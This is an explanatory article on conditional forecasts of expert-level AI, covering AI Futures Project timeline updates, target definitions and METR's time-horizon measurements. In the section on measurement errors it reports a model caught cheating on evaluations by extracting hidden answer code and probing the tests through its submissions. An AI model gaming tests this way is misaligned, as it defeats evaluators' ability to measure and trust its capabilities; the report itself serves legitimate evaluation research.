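# Conditional forecasts of when AI could perform most expert cognitive work

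## What a conditional forecast of expert-level AI says

Forecasters of expert-level AI estimate when machines will be able to do most of the thinking work that now takes a trained specialist. Research groups, survey teams and individual writers have published many such dates. Nearly all depend on some assumption, most often that nobody deliberately slows AI development. A probability or date that comes with such an assumption is a conditional forecast, and the assumption is its condition.

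Most of the systems at issue are language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text how to continue a passage, and can therefore answer questions or write code. In the learning stage, called training, computers adjust billions of numbers inside the model to improve its output. Training a model, running the finished model, and doing experiments to find better methods all require computing power, or "compute", meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them. A language model becomes an agent when developers give it tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and let it work through a task over many steps without a person directing each one. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models.

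In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes regular forecasts of AI progress, admitted that its forecasters had not settled whether they were predicting when a milestone will actually appear or when it would appear if development went as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it. Their supplementary documents implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns, but in practice they "hadn't thought much about this", and some of them had explicitly assumed there would be none. They decided that all their forecasts from then on would assume the fastest feasible development, because they thought this more informative than guessing how likely various levels of slowdown were.

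The admission complicates any comparison with their earlier dates. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's executive director, gave even odds that AI would take over coding at a leading company by mid 2028. By August his even-odds date was November 2027. New evidence and better modelling probably account for most of the change. Still, the change is hard to interpret because the August date has a definite condition, while the meaning of the April date is uncertain.

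### The parts of a forecast

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) sets out the August forecast in full. That forecast has the four parts that any forecast of this kind needs. Its target is an Automated Coder, an AI good enough at coding that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This target is much narrower than expert work in general. The forecast's condition is that AI development proceeds at the fastest feasible pace. Each author assigns probabilities to dates, and a method connects those probabilities to evidence.

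The method combines arithmetic with judgement. The authors extrapolate three measured or estimated quantities: the length of coding task that AI can complete, the speed-up that AI gives programmers, and the revenue of the leading AI developer. They guess what task length and revenue would correspond to an Automated Coder. For the speed-up, they estimate its current size and growth rate, and their computer model uses these to calculate when an Automated Coder would arrive. The model turns all these estimates into dates, with each author choosing how much weight to give each quantity. Each then adjusts the result by hand. Kokotajlo moved his date one month earlier. Eli Lifland moved his later to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. Brendan Halstead thought the model's forecast was too confident and lowered its probabilities. Because their inputs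 and adjustments differed, they arrived at even-odds dates of November 2027, January 2030 and January 2029 respectively.

In symbols, each of them is estimating

P(T ≤ t | C)

where T is the unknown date on which the target is reached, t is a calendar date of the forecaster's choosing, and C is the condition. The upright bar reads "given that". The whole expression is the probability that the target arrives on or before t, given that the condition holds.

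### Medians, percentiles and long tails

One date cannot carry a whole forecast, since the probability grows as t moves later. Halstead gave enough points to trace his curve:

| Date (t) | Halstead's probability of an Automated Coder by then, given the condition |
|---|---|
| January 2027 | 10% |
| January 2029 | 50% |
| January 2030 | 60% |
| January 2035 | 80% |
| January 2050 | 90% |

The date in the 50% row is the median. Halstead thinks the Automated Coder is as likely to arrive after January 2029 as before it, not that it will arrive in that month. The 10% and 90% rows are the 10th and 90th percentiles, and the span between them is called an 80% interval because the forecaster puts 80% of the probability there.

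Halstead's curve takes two years to climb from 10% to 50% and another twenty-one to reach 90%. Lifland's is more lopsided, with the same three percentiles at June 2027, January 2030 and October 2070. This pattern, called a long right tail, arises because the target cannot arrive earlier than today, whereas an unforeseen obstacle could delay it by decades. Lifland assumes that nobody holds development back, so the 10% he leaves for dates after October 2070 allows for technical difficulty. A forecast without that assumption would also have to allow for a treaty or a ban.

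When a forecast has a long tail of later years, the most likely year usually falls before the median, and readers easily confuse the two. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described in detail how AI might overtake human researchers in 2027. In November 2025 they added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", saying that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. The supplement *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) had given the numbers from the start. It estimated the arrival date of a "superhuman coder", a target similar to the Automated Coder but somewhat more demanding. Lifland's overall median was 2030, with an 80% interval from 2026 to beyond 2050. Jurkovic's median was 2028, and three professional forecasters they consulted had a combined median of 2033.

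### From a conditional probability to an overall one

Besides P(T ≤ t | C), a forecast of what will actually happen requires the probability that the condition holds and a second forecast for the case in which it fails. The law of total probability combines the three.

Take an invented forecaster who gives a 60% chance that some target arrives by 2030 if nobody slows development down, and a 20% chance if somebody does. She thinks it 70% likely that there will be no slowdown. Then

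P(T ≤ 2030) = (0.60 × 0.70) + (0.20 × 0.30) = 0.42 + 0.06 = 0.48

In a hypothetical set of 100 possible futures, 70 have no slowdown, and AI reaches the target by 2030 in 42 of them. The other 30 have a slowdown, and it does so in 6 of them, for a total of 48 out of 100.

Her forecast for 2030 is 60% under the condition and 48% overall. Because these figures fall on either side of 50%, her median date is before 2030 under the condition but after it overall. A journalist who cites her 60% without the condition, and writes that she thinks the target "more likely than not by 2030", has reported the opposite of her overall view.

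If she then reads the political news and cuts the chance of no slowdown from 70% to 40%, her overall probability drops to 36% (0.24 + 0.12), though she has learned nothing about the technology. An unconditional forecast mixes political and technical beliefs, so an outsider who sees it move cannot tell which belief changed. This is a fair argument for the choice the AI Futures Project made in August.

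But this choice makes the forecast less useful to officials deciding whether to act. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, point out that an official can learn little from a bare 20% chance of some event about whether a given action would shift it. They want forecasters to ask how the dates would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios. To make that comparison, an official needs both the 60% without a slowdown and the 20% with one. The AI Futures Project's forecast gives only the figure without a slowdown. The figure with one is harder to produce, since "a slowdown" might mean anything from a month's pause at one company to an international treaty.

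### How the condition gets lost

In November 2026 the group published a much more alarming update, after METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, reported that progress at the AI company Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. The new forecast by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, was that a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that a company would prefer to the best human researchers working without AI, will probably arrive in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The condition sits in a parenthesis in the body of the post. The post's subtitle has no such parenthesis: "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". (An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI faster and faster.)

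Kokotajlo announced the post in nearly the same words as the subtitle, again without the condition. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) put his sentence first in a list of alarming quotations without mentioning the assumption behind it. The blogger Zvi gave readers more context in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, printing Lifland's longer version, including the parenthesis, right after Kokotajlo's short one. He added that collective action by companies or governments to limit the pace would push the dates back.

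A summary can drop a forecast's probability as well as its condition. The same November post gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, will arrive before 2028. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that range correctly but then shortens it to "In short, they predict superintelligence in 2027." At the lower end of the range, such AI is more likely not to arrive by then.

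The missing parenthesis matters because Lifland and his co-authors go on to call for an industry-wide pause in frontier development, or at least a substantial slowdown, which would make their own condition false. If the companies did stop early in 2027 and the year ended without a Superhuman AI Researcher, someone who had seen only the headline would mark the forecast as a failure, even though the parenthesis shows that it was never tested. How to score the forecast in that case remains an open question.

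### Stated and silent conditions

Lifland and Jurkovic state their conditions more fully than most, so a reader can check each one against events. In their 2025 chart, they assume no large-scale catastrophe (such as a solar flare, a pandemic or nuclear war), no slowdown by governments or the companies themselves, and no significant disruption of supply chains.

Small changes in wording change what a forecast covers, even among overlapping groups of authors. If a pandemic shut chip factories for a year, the 2025 condition would fail and the forecast would no longer apply. The November 2026 condition would still hold, because nobody would have slowed AI development on purpose, and a late arrival would count against the forecasters. The August wording, "as fast as is technically feasible", is stricter if read literally. Even a company running short of money might break that condition, although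 the only example the authors give is government intervention.

The 2025 supplement is also less clear than its list suggests. Its final, "all-things-considered" dates account for outside influences such as geopolitics and macroeconomics, but a ban on chip exports would be both a geopolitical event and a supply disruption. It is unclear from the supplement whether Lifland lowered his probabilities to allow for such a ban or assumed there would not be one. The group did not address this ambiguity in print for another sixteen months.

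Silent conditions are assumptions that nobody states next to the forecast number. Some underlie a whole body of work. Sarma and colleagues at RAND note in their introduction that their analysis "largely assumes" that investment, scaling and improvement will continue on their present course, even if at varying rates. They write that a technical plateau, bottlenecks in computing power, tighter credit, public backlash or regulation could end it. AI research has gone through such "winters" before, but they chose not to work out what another would mean. They state the assumption once, near the front of a long document, so a date quoted from a later chapter appears without it. The sceptics whom Mother Jones describes question the same assumption, observing that recent gains came with huge infusions of money and computing power that may not continue.

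Other unstated conditions are built into the models themselves. Tadepalli identifies one in the AI Futures Project's model, which treats the step from superhuman AI research to expert-level performance in everything else as another milestone of AI research. People who expect expert-level AI much later tend to dispute this step because competence in other fields may depend on data that has to be collected in the world. In August, Lifland himself identified another, the implicit assumption that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. He moved his own forecast slightly later to compensate, so his published date depends on that assumption less than the model's output does, if at all.

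One way to sort these cases is to ask what the forecaster would say if the assumption failed. If she would say that the forecast no longer applied, the assumption was a condition and should have been stated with the date. It was not a condition if she would accept that she had been wrong, and her probabilities should already have allowed for its failure. The RAND analysis is conditional on there being no technical plateau. The AI Futures Project's condition does not rule one out, because development that has hit a plateau may still be going as fast as is technically feasible. If a forecaster using that condition had expected an Automated Coder by the time of the plateau, she would have been wrong.

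## How "most expert cognitive work" is defined

Two forecasters can accept the same condition and still publish dates decades apart because they are forecasting different things. Many use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do almost everything people can do. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which describes the model the group released that December, uses AGI only as a loose label and attaches its dates to narrower targets with exact tests.

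### What a definition has to settle

A definition of "most expert cognitive work" has to specify how much of the work AI must do, how well, how fast and at what cost. It also has to specify how long the AI must work without supervision, and whether people must actually be using it or it must only be capable of doing the work. An author can tighten any one of these requirements without changing the others, so the definitions don't fall into a simple order from easiest to hardest to meet.

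Metaculus, a website that pools many people's forecasts, has separate questions about "weak" and "strong" AGI, each with concrete criteria for resolving it. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours argues that the site's AGI definition is both too strict and too loose. The definition requires robotics, which lags behind other abilities, so an AI that could do most remote jobs might still fail. But it does not require long independent projects or new scientific ideas, so a different AI might pass and still be useless for most remote jobs.

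The share of work is often the vaguest part of a definition. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as able to do "most economically valuable work", and Sarma and colleagues object that this leaves open which tasks qualify and how many make up "most". They also describe an approach by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, which scores AI on ten areas of human cognition taken from psychology. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%, with severe weaknesses in long-term memory. The overall score can therefore rise a lot while AI still lacks an ability that most jobs need.

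Definitions also differ in which humans they compare AI with. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked about machines that could do most professions as well as a typical person. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a report on the institute's standing panel of forecasters, requires AGI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set a higher standard in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which introduced "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. The full definition, which he repeated in *The Adolescence of Technology*, is unusually specific about working conditions. Powerful AI completes tasks of hours, days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification when needed. It can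 use anything available to a person working remotely. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

### The tests for AC, SAR and TED-AI

The AI Futures Project's tests are thought experiments. An AI counts as an Automated Coder (AC) if a present-day leading AI company could replace all its human coders with it, using at most 5% of the company's compute, and still work as fast as it would with the coders and no AI. Without such a limit on compute, an AI that needed a whole data centre to replace one programmer might count.

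A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) must also have "research taste", the judgement needed to choose research directions, select experiments and learn from their results. Its judgement must be as good as that of a staff in which every researcher has become as skilled as the best one. It must meet this standard using 1% of the company's compute, and qualify as an Automated Coder using the usual 5%. Coding gets the larger allowance because people now put more labour into coding than into choosing experiments.

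The definition of "Superhuman AI Researcher" (SAR) used to be stricter. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, required a SAR to finish tasks 30 times faster than the best human researcher and to run as 30 agents for every human researcher in the company. They set the same two requirements for their superhuman coder. The December definition of SAR dropped both requirements, so SAR forecasts from April 2025 and from 2026 are not for the same kind of system.

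The definition of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) covers work outside AI companies. Given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, TED-AI could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. It must be able to do any 10% of those jobs at once using half of the country's AI compute. A system that only just met this requirement could do about 20% of them with all of the country's AI compute, if compute use grew in proportion to the number of jobs. TED-AI could therefore exist while there was still too little compute to replace most office workers. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues shortened the definition to AIs that "can automate all white-collar work", which omits the compute limit and the 5% of remote jobs that TED-AI need not be able to automate.

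| Target | Work covered | Standard | Further terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | All coding at a leading AI company | Matches the company's human coders working without AI | At most 5% of the company's compute |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), since December 2025 | All AI research at the company | Matches a staff as skilled as its best researcher | 1% of compute for research taste; must also be an AC |
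| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | 95% of US remote jobs | At least as good as top experts | Any tenth of the jobs on half of US AI compute |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Every possible task | Outperforms humans | Machines work unaided |
| Full automation of labour | All human occupations | Fully automatable | Sources differ on whether deployment is required |
| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | Every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than the 90th-percentile professional | Mainly physical occupations do not count |
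| Weak and strong AGI, Metaculus | Concrete criteria; the strong version includes robotics | Meets the stated criteria | No long independent projects required |
| AGI, OpenAI charter | "Most economically valuable work" | At or above human level | "Most" has no stated threshold |
| Powerful AI, Amodei | Most relevant fields, through a computer | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner | Weeks-long tasks; millions of copies at 10–100 times human speed |

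Sarma and colleagues rank TED-AI above HLMI because TED-AI must match experts, while HLMI must match only typical workers. This ranking depends on Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI. AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, uses the same term for machines that outperform humans at every task. An AI that did every remote job extremely well but could not repair a boiler would count as TED-AI and not as HLMI under AI Impacts' definition.

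### How much the wording changes the date

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues explain the 69-year gap by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. However, the AI Futures Project gives the wording as all human occupations becoming "fully automatable", which can happen long before they are automated.

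If that wording is right, the gap is hard to justify. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every possible task should be able to do any occupation. People asked about occupations may picture nurses and judges being replaced, while people asked about tasks may picture something closer to a benchmark. Whatever the cause, the 69-year gap should not be read as the experts' estimate of how long deployment takes.

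Sarma and colleagues apply the survey result to both meanings of HLMI, "every task" in one chapter and "most human professions" in another. Language models drafted most of the text, and Sarma and colleagues list inconsistent terminology among the recurring faults they had to correct. The difference matters because the second target is much easier. If respondents expected machines to surpass people at everything by 2047, they would presumably have named an earlier year for machines to do most jobs passably.

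Forecast dates also depend on how the question is framed, even when the definition stays the same. Forecasters can be asked for the probability that a milestone will be reached by a given year, or for the year by which it will reach a given probability, such as 50%. Someone with consistent beliefs would give matching answers, but the 2023 respondents did not, and the AI Futures Project calls the effect "huge". Sarma and colleagues report that framing can shift estimates for a single definition by ten to fifteen years.

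Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the HLMI median moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, and the median for full automation moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. The 13-year change is about the size of a framing effect, but if both surveys asked in the same way, the bias would largely cancel out in the comparison. The direction of such changes is therefore better evidence than the dates themselves. A ten-year difference between two surveys with different questions is weak evidence that their respondents disagree about AI.

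### Speed, copies and waiting

Amodei's definition and the April 2025 supplements require AI that works faster than people. How much this speeds up a project depends on how fast each copy produces output, how many copies run in parallel, and how long they wait for experiments or people.

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), another *AI 2027* supplement, projects that in early 2027 one copy of a leading company's research model would produce about 230 tokens per second. Dean puts human thinking at about 10 words per second, so a copy would think about 20 times faster than a person.

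The company could make each copy faster, but it would have to run fewer. A chip has to read the model from memory for every token, and copies on the same chip can share that reading. Dean calculates the two extremes for 1,000 chips of a type he expects in 2027. The chips could run as many as 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each or, if set up for speed, 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each. The faster setup makes each copy 30 times faster but cuts total output from about 20 million tokens per second to 1.35 million.

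Dean expects companies to choose something in between. His quarterly figures rise from 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second in early 2027 to 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second by the end of the year. His summary gives a million copies at 500 words per second for the end of 2027, about twice the total output. These are projections for a company in one scenario, and a factor of two is probably well within their error.

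Kokotajlo and Lifland convert such figures into labour. They assume 200,000 copies of a Superhuman AI Researcher in the older sense, each producing about 400 tokens per second, and treat them as equivalent to 50,000 agents that finish tasks 30 times faster than the best humans. These agents would supply as much labour as 1.5 million top researchers (50,000 × 30). Since the definition calls for 30 agents per human researcher, the company would have about 1,700 human researchers, and its research labour would have grown roughly 900-fold. However, Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast that its algorithms would improve only 25 times faster.

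Most of the difference comes from waiting. A rule from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, gives the arithmetic. Let p be the share of a project's time that goes on work AI can speed up, and s the factor by which AI speeds it up. The rest of the project takes as long as before. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which people spend 80 thinking, reading and writing code, and 20 waiting for experiments to finish or for colleagues to make decisions. A worker who is 30 times faster does the 80 days of work in 2.7 days. The waiting still takes 20 days, so the project takes 22.7 days, which is 4.4 times faster than before, and no worker, however fast, could finish it in less than 20.

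| Share of project time that AI speeds up (p) | Project speed-up with a 30-fold faster worker | Project speed-up with an infinitely fast worker |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2 |
| 80% | 4.4 | 5 |
| 90% | 7.7 | 10 |
| 99% | 23 | 100 |

More copies of an AI do not shorten the wait for one experiment. They can run other experiments in the meantime if the company has spare chips, but chips tend to be scarce in AI research.

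Kokotajlo and Lifland use a different calculation for the same problem. Researchers who think 30 times faster have only a thirtieth as much compute per hour of thinking. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this would cut progress per hour of thinking to 22% of normal, so a company whose staff all became 30 times faster would progress about 7 times faster (30 × 0.22).

The 22% rests on thin evidence, an informal poll in which six AI safety researchers gave a median answer that a tenth of their compute would leave them working at 60% of their present speed. The paper lowers this to 40%, on the grounds that researchers at leading companies depend more on compute, and then extrapolates to a thirtieth of the compute. Extending the original 60% at a constant rate would have given a speed-up of about 14 instead of 7. The paper gets from 7 to 25 by allowing for the 30-fold larger workforce (a factor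 of 3) and for every agent being as good as the best researcher (a factor of 2.5), then reducing the result because near-identical copies share blind spots. It also multiplies together a separate list of possible speed-ups to get 417, but rejects that figure as too high.

They estimate that the superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster and algorithmic progress about 5 times faster. They also describe a way around Amdahl's law, which assumes that the project keeps the same mix of steps. When coding takes almost no effort, a team can spend less time waiting by checking every experiment for bugs before running it, stopping failures early, and favouring research that needs fewer chips.

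Waits are longer outside computing. Amodei notes that biologists must wait days or weeks for cells to grow, that animal experiments take months, and that human trials often take years. He guesses that powerful AI would fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years, a tenfold speed-up, although each copy might think 100 times faster than a person. He is "very skeptical" of a century's progress in one year, because some experiments depend on the results of others. In a later essay, he writes that AI can operate "hundreds of times faster than humans" and, in the same sentence, that it would take ten cognitive actions for every one a human takes. These figures are compatible if the first describes a single copy and the second describes the net advantage after delays, though he does not draw that distinction there.

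### Being able to do the work and doing it

Sarma and colleagues separate three events that forecasts often merge: capability, deployment and social change. Capability arrives when an AI that can do the work exists somewhere, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when businesses put it into widely used products and routines. Social change begins when the effects become measurable in productivity, employment or the balance of power between states. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 can therefore both be right.

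A forecast of when AI "could perform" most expert work concerns only capability. AC, SAR, TED-AI, powerful AI and HLMI are all capability targets. "Transformative AI" is defined by its impact, usually as a change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution. A forecast date for TED-AI is not a forecast of when lawyers and accountants will lose their jobs, because that also depends on deployment, which the source did not forecast.

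History gives no firm estimate of the delay. American factories began to adopt electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, though using a chatbot is a much smaller step than reorganising a firm around it. Capable AI might also help firms adopt it. But a company may have reasons to keep its best system to itself. In Dean's projection, the leading company delays releasing its newest models in 2027 because they are so useful for its own research.

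The choice of event also affects what governments should watch. An AI that helps attackers break into computer networks can do harm before any business adopts it, so Sarma and colleagues advise tying security measures to capability. Labour and education policy can wait for evidence from the economy. In war games held in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with their definition of AGI and how much time they thought they had.

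Capability is the hardest of the three to observe from outside. Surveys and company accounts record deployment, and economic statistics eventually show social change. But testing capability directly is impractical, because a company would have to dismiss all its programmers to find out whether its AI is an Automated Coder, and a trial of a candidate TED-AI would require half of the country's AI chips.

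## Projecting how long AI can work on its own

Direct tests of capability are impractical, so forecasters extrapolate from things they can measure now. They most often use the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR devised this measure, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the method in full.

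An AI's two-hour time horizon refers to the time a skilled person would need for a task, which serves as a measure of the task's difficulty. The AI does not necessarily work alone for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For example, picking out which of four files is a shell script takes a person three seconds, writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. The researchers timed professionals with about five years' experience on most of the tasks and used the average time of the successful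 attempts as each task's length. They had to estimate the length of 21 tasks.

They then ran each AI agent about eight times on every task, marked each run as a success or a failure, and fitted a curve to the results:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the task's length for humans, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability. Each agent has its own fitted h and β. When t equals h, the bracketed term is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which p is 80%.

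The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Over the whole period it doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon grew at almost the same rate but was four to six times shorter.

In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of tasks, re-estimated 14 models, and found that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much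 longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

### From a horizon to a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, then

months to target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present horizon)

The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining. Going from 16 hours to 80 hours (two working weeks) takes log₂(5), or 2.3 doublings. Going from 16 hours to a working month, which Kwa and colleagues define as 167 hours, takes 3.4 doublings.

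A 16-hour horizon at 50% success implies a horizon of roughly 3 hours at 80% success. This assumes a ratio of about five between the two, which is in the middle of the range that Kwa and colleagues found. The table counts from April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

| Horizon and target | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success, 16 to 80 hours | 6.8 months (October 2026) | 9.3 months (January 2027) | 16.3 months (August 2027) |
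| 50% success, 16 to 167 hours | 9.9 months (February 2027) | 13.5 months (May 2027) | 23.7 months (March 2028) |
| 80% success, 3 to 80 hours | 13.9 months (June 2027) | 18.9 months (November 2027) | 33.2 months (January 2029) |
| 80% success, 3 to 167 hours | 17.0 months (September 2027) | 23.2 months (March 2028) | 40.6 months (August 2029) |

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that if the trend holds, AI could do tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks. The table's projections match this at both success rates if the doubling time is four months, but only at the 50% success rate if it is seven months.

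All these dates assume that the trend won't change. This is a stricter assumption than that nobody deliberately slows development, because it also fails if chips run short or AI starts to speed up its own development. It failed in the first year after o3. If the time horizon had doubled every seven months, it would have grown from o3's 110 minutes to about 6 hours by April 2026, but METR measured at least 16 hours. The forecast and the measurement are based on different sets of tasks, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Kwa and colleagues had forecast a one-month horizon by mid-2029, or 2027 if the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued. They also warned that most of their uncertainty came from possible changes in the trend and from differences between test tasks and real ones, which their error bars didn't cover.

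### Errors at the top of the scale

The longest tasks in the original set took people about 30 hours, but most were much shorter. When a model completes nearly all the tasks, little data is left to determine the upper end of its fitted curve, so small choices in the analysis affect the estimate more. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in regularization, a part of the curve-fitting that discourages extreme values. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less.

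If the horizon doubles every four months, a starting horizon 20% lower delays every target by only 1.3 months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, examines a larger source of error, the measured times people take to complete the tasks. METR treats each task's length as exactly known, although the estimate may rest on a few attempts and leaves out people who failed. If the human times were all wrong by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would move the dates by almost five months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

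This is reassuring about the slope, except for one possibility that ErnestScribbler could not test. METR's best people may have worked on the hardest tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. The distortion would grow with task length, so it could also change the doubling time.

Cheating is harder to correct for. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such runs. Counting them all as failures may understate what the model could do without cheating, while counting them as successes gives it credit for cheating.

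By September, METR was using a different kind of evidence. It tested Claude Opus 5.5's capabilities on five tasks related to AI research, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. These tasks are closer to what forecasters want to know about, but five tasks don't establish a trend.

### Clean tasks, messy work and dependable success

METR's tasks are self-contained, with instructions that a newcomer can follow and a result that a computer can score, but most jobs are messier. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as a changing environment or limited resources. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, but there was no sign that progress on them was slower. If that held for real work, messiness would delay the projected dates by a fixed amount without slowing the trend.

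Newcomers to a project also work more slowly than people who know it. On a small set of METR's own software fixes, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the code's maintainers, and the AI results matched the contractors' times. On that evidence, a task that takes METR's test-takers 16 hours might take somebody who knows the project one to three hours.

GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who doesn't know in advance which group a task falls into has to check everything. If the curve kept its shape, a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% and a 3-hour horizon at 80% would be 95% reliable only on tasks of about half an hour, and 99% reliable only on tasks of about five minutes. These last two figures are implied by the formula, not measured.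 METR publishes no 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has the best data from real work. Between March and October, the estimated success rate of agents working alone rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models.

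In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's data and a similar chart from Google to argue that horizon forecasts badly overstate what AI can do. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible assignments, and about 9 minutes at Google. Horizons projected from METR's tests are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

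A constant 33-fold gap would only mean a delay of about 20 months, or five doublings at four months each. Naam makes the stronger claim that the gap is widening, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

OpenAI's published figures allow a rough check. If typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, a logistic curve through each month's two success rates gives the task length at which agents succeed 50% of the time as about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The length at which they succeed 80% of the time barely grows, from about 13 minutes to 16. Each curve is based on only two points, and the 80% lengths are far shorter than the tasks used to fit it. Still, the calculation suggests how METR and Naam could both be right. Agents may be finishing many more long tasks while continuing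 to fail a minority of short ones. Forecasts of AI that replaces people, as an Automated Coder must, depend more on the 80% figure.

The November update also reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and a score steers it towards what worked. A computer can check the answers in those fields. The method is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because the choice may take months to prove right or wrong. Forecasters who extrapolate from checkable tasks to all expert work assume that the skill carries over.

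### Whether the trend bends

*METR Time Horizons*, a blog post about the January update, estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027 because of the cost of reinforcement learning. A company can multiply its spending on reinforcement learning quickly while it takes a small share of the computing budget, but once that share is large, the spending can grow only about as fast as the budget. Despite the expected slowdown, the post's median forecast is three years to AGI.

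Others expect the doublings to come faster as the horizon grows. An AI able to plan, check its work and recover from mistakes might manage a year-long task almost as well as a month-long one, and Kwa and colleagues note that an AGI could technically have an infinite horizon. The data up to March 2025 don't support faster doublings. METR found that an exponential fitted the data much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

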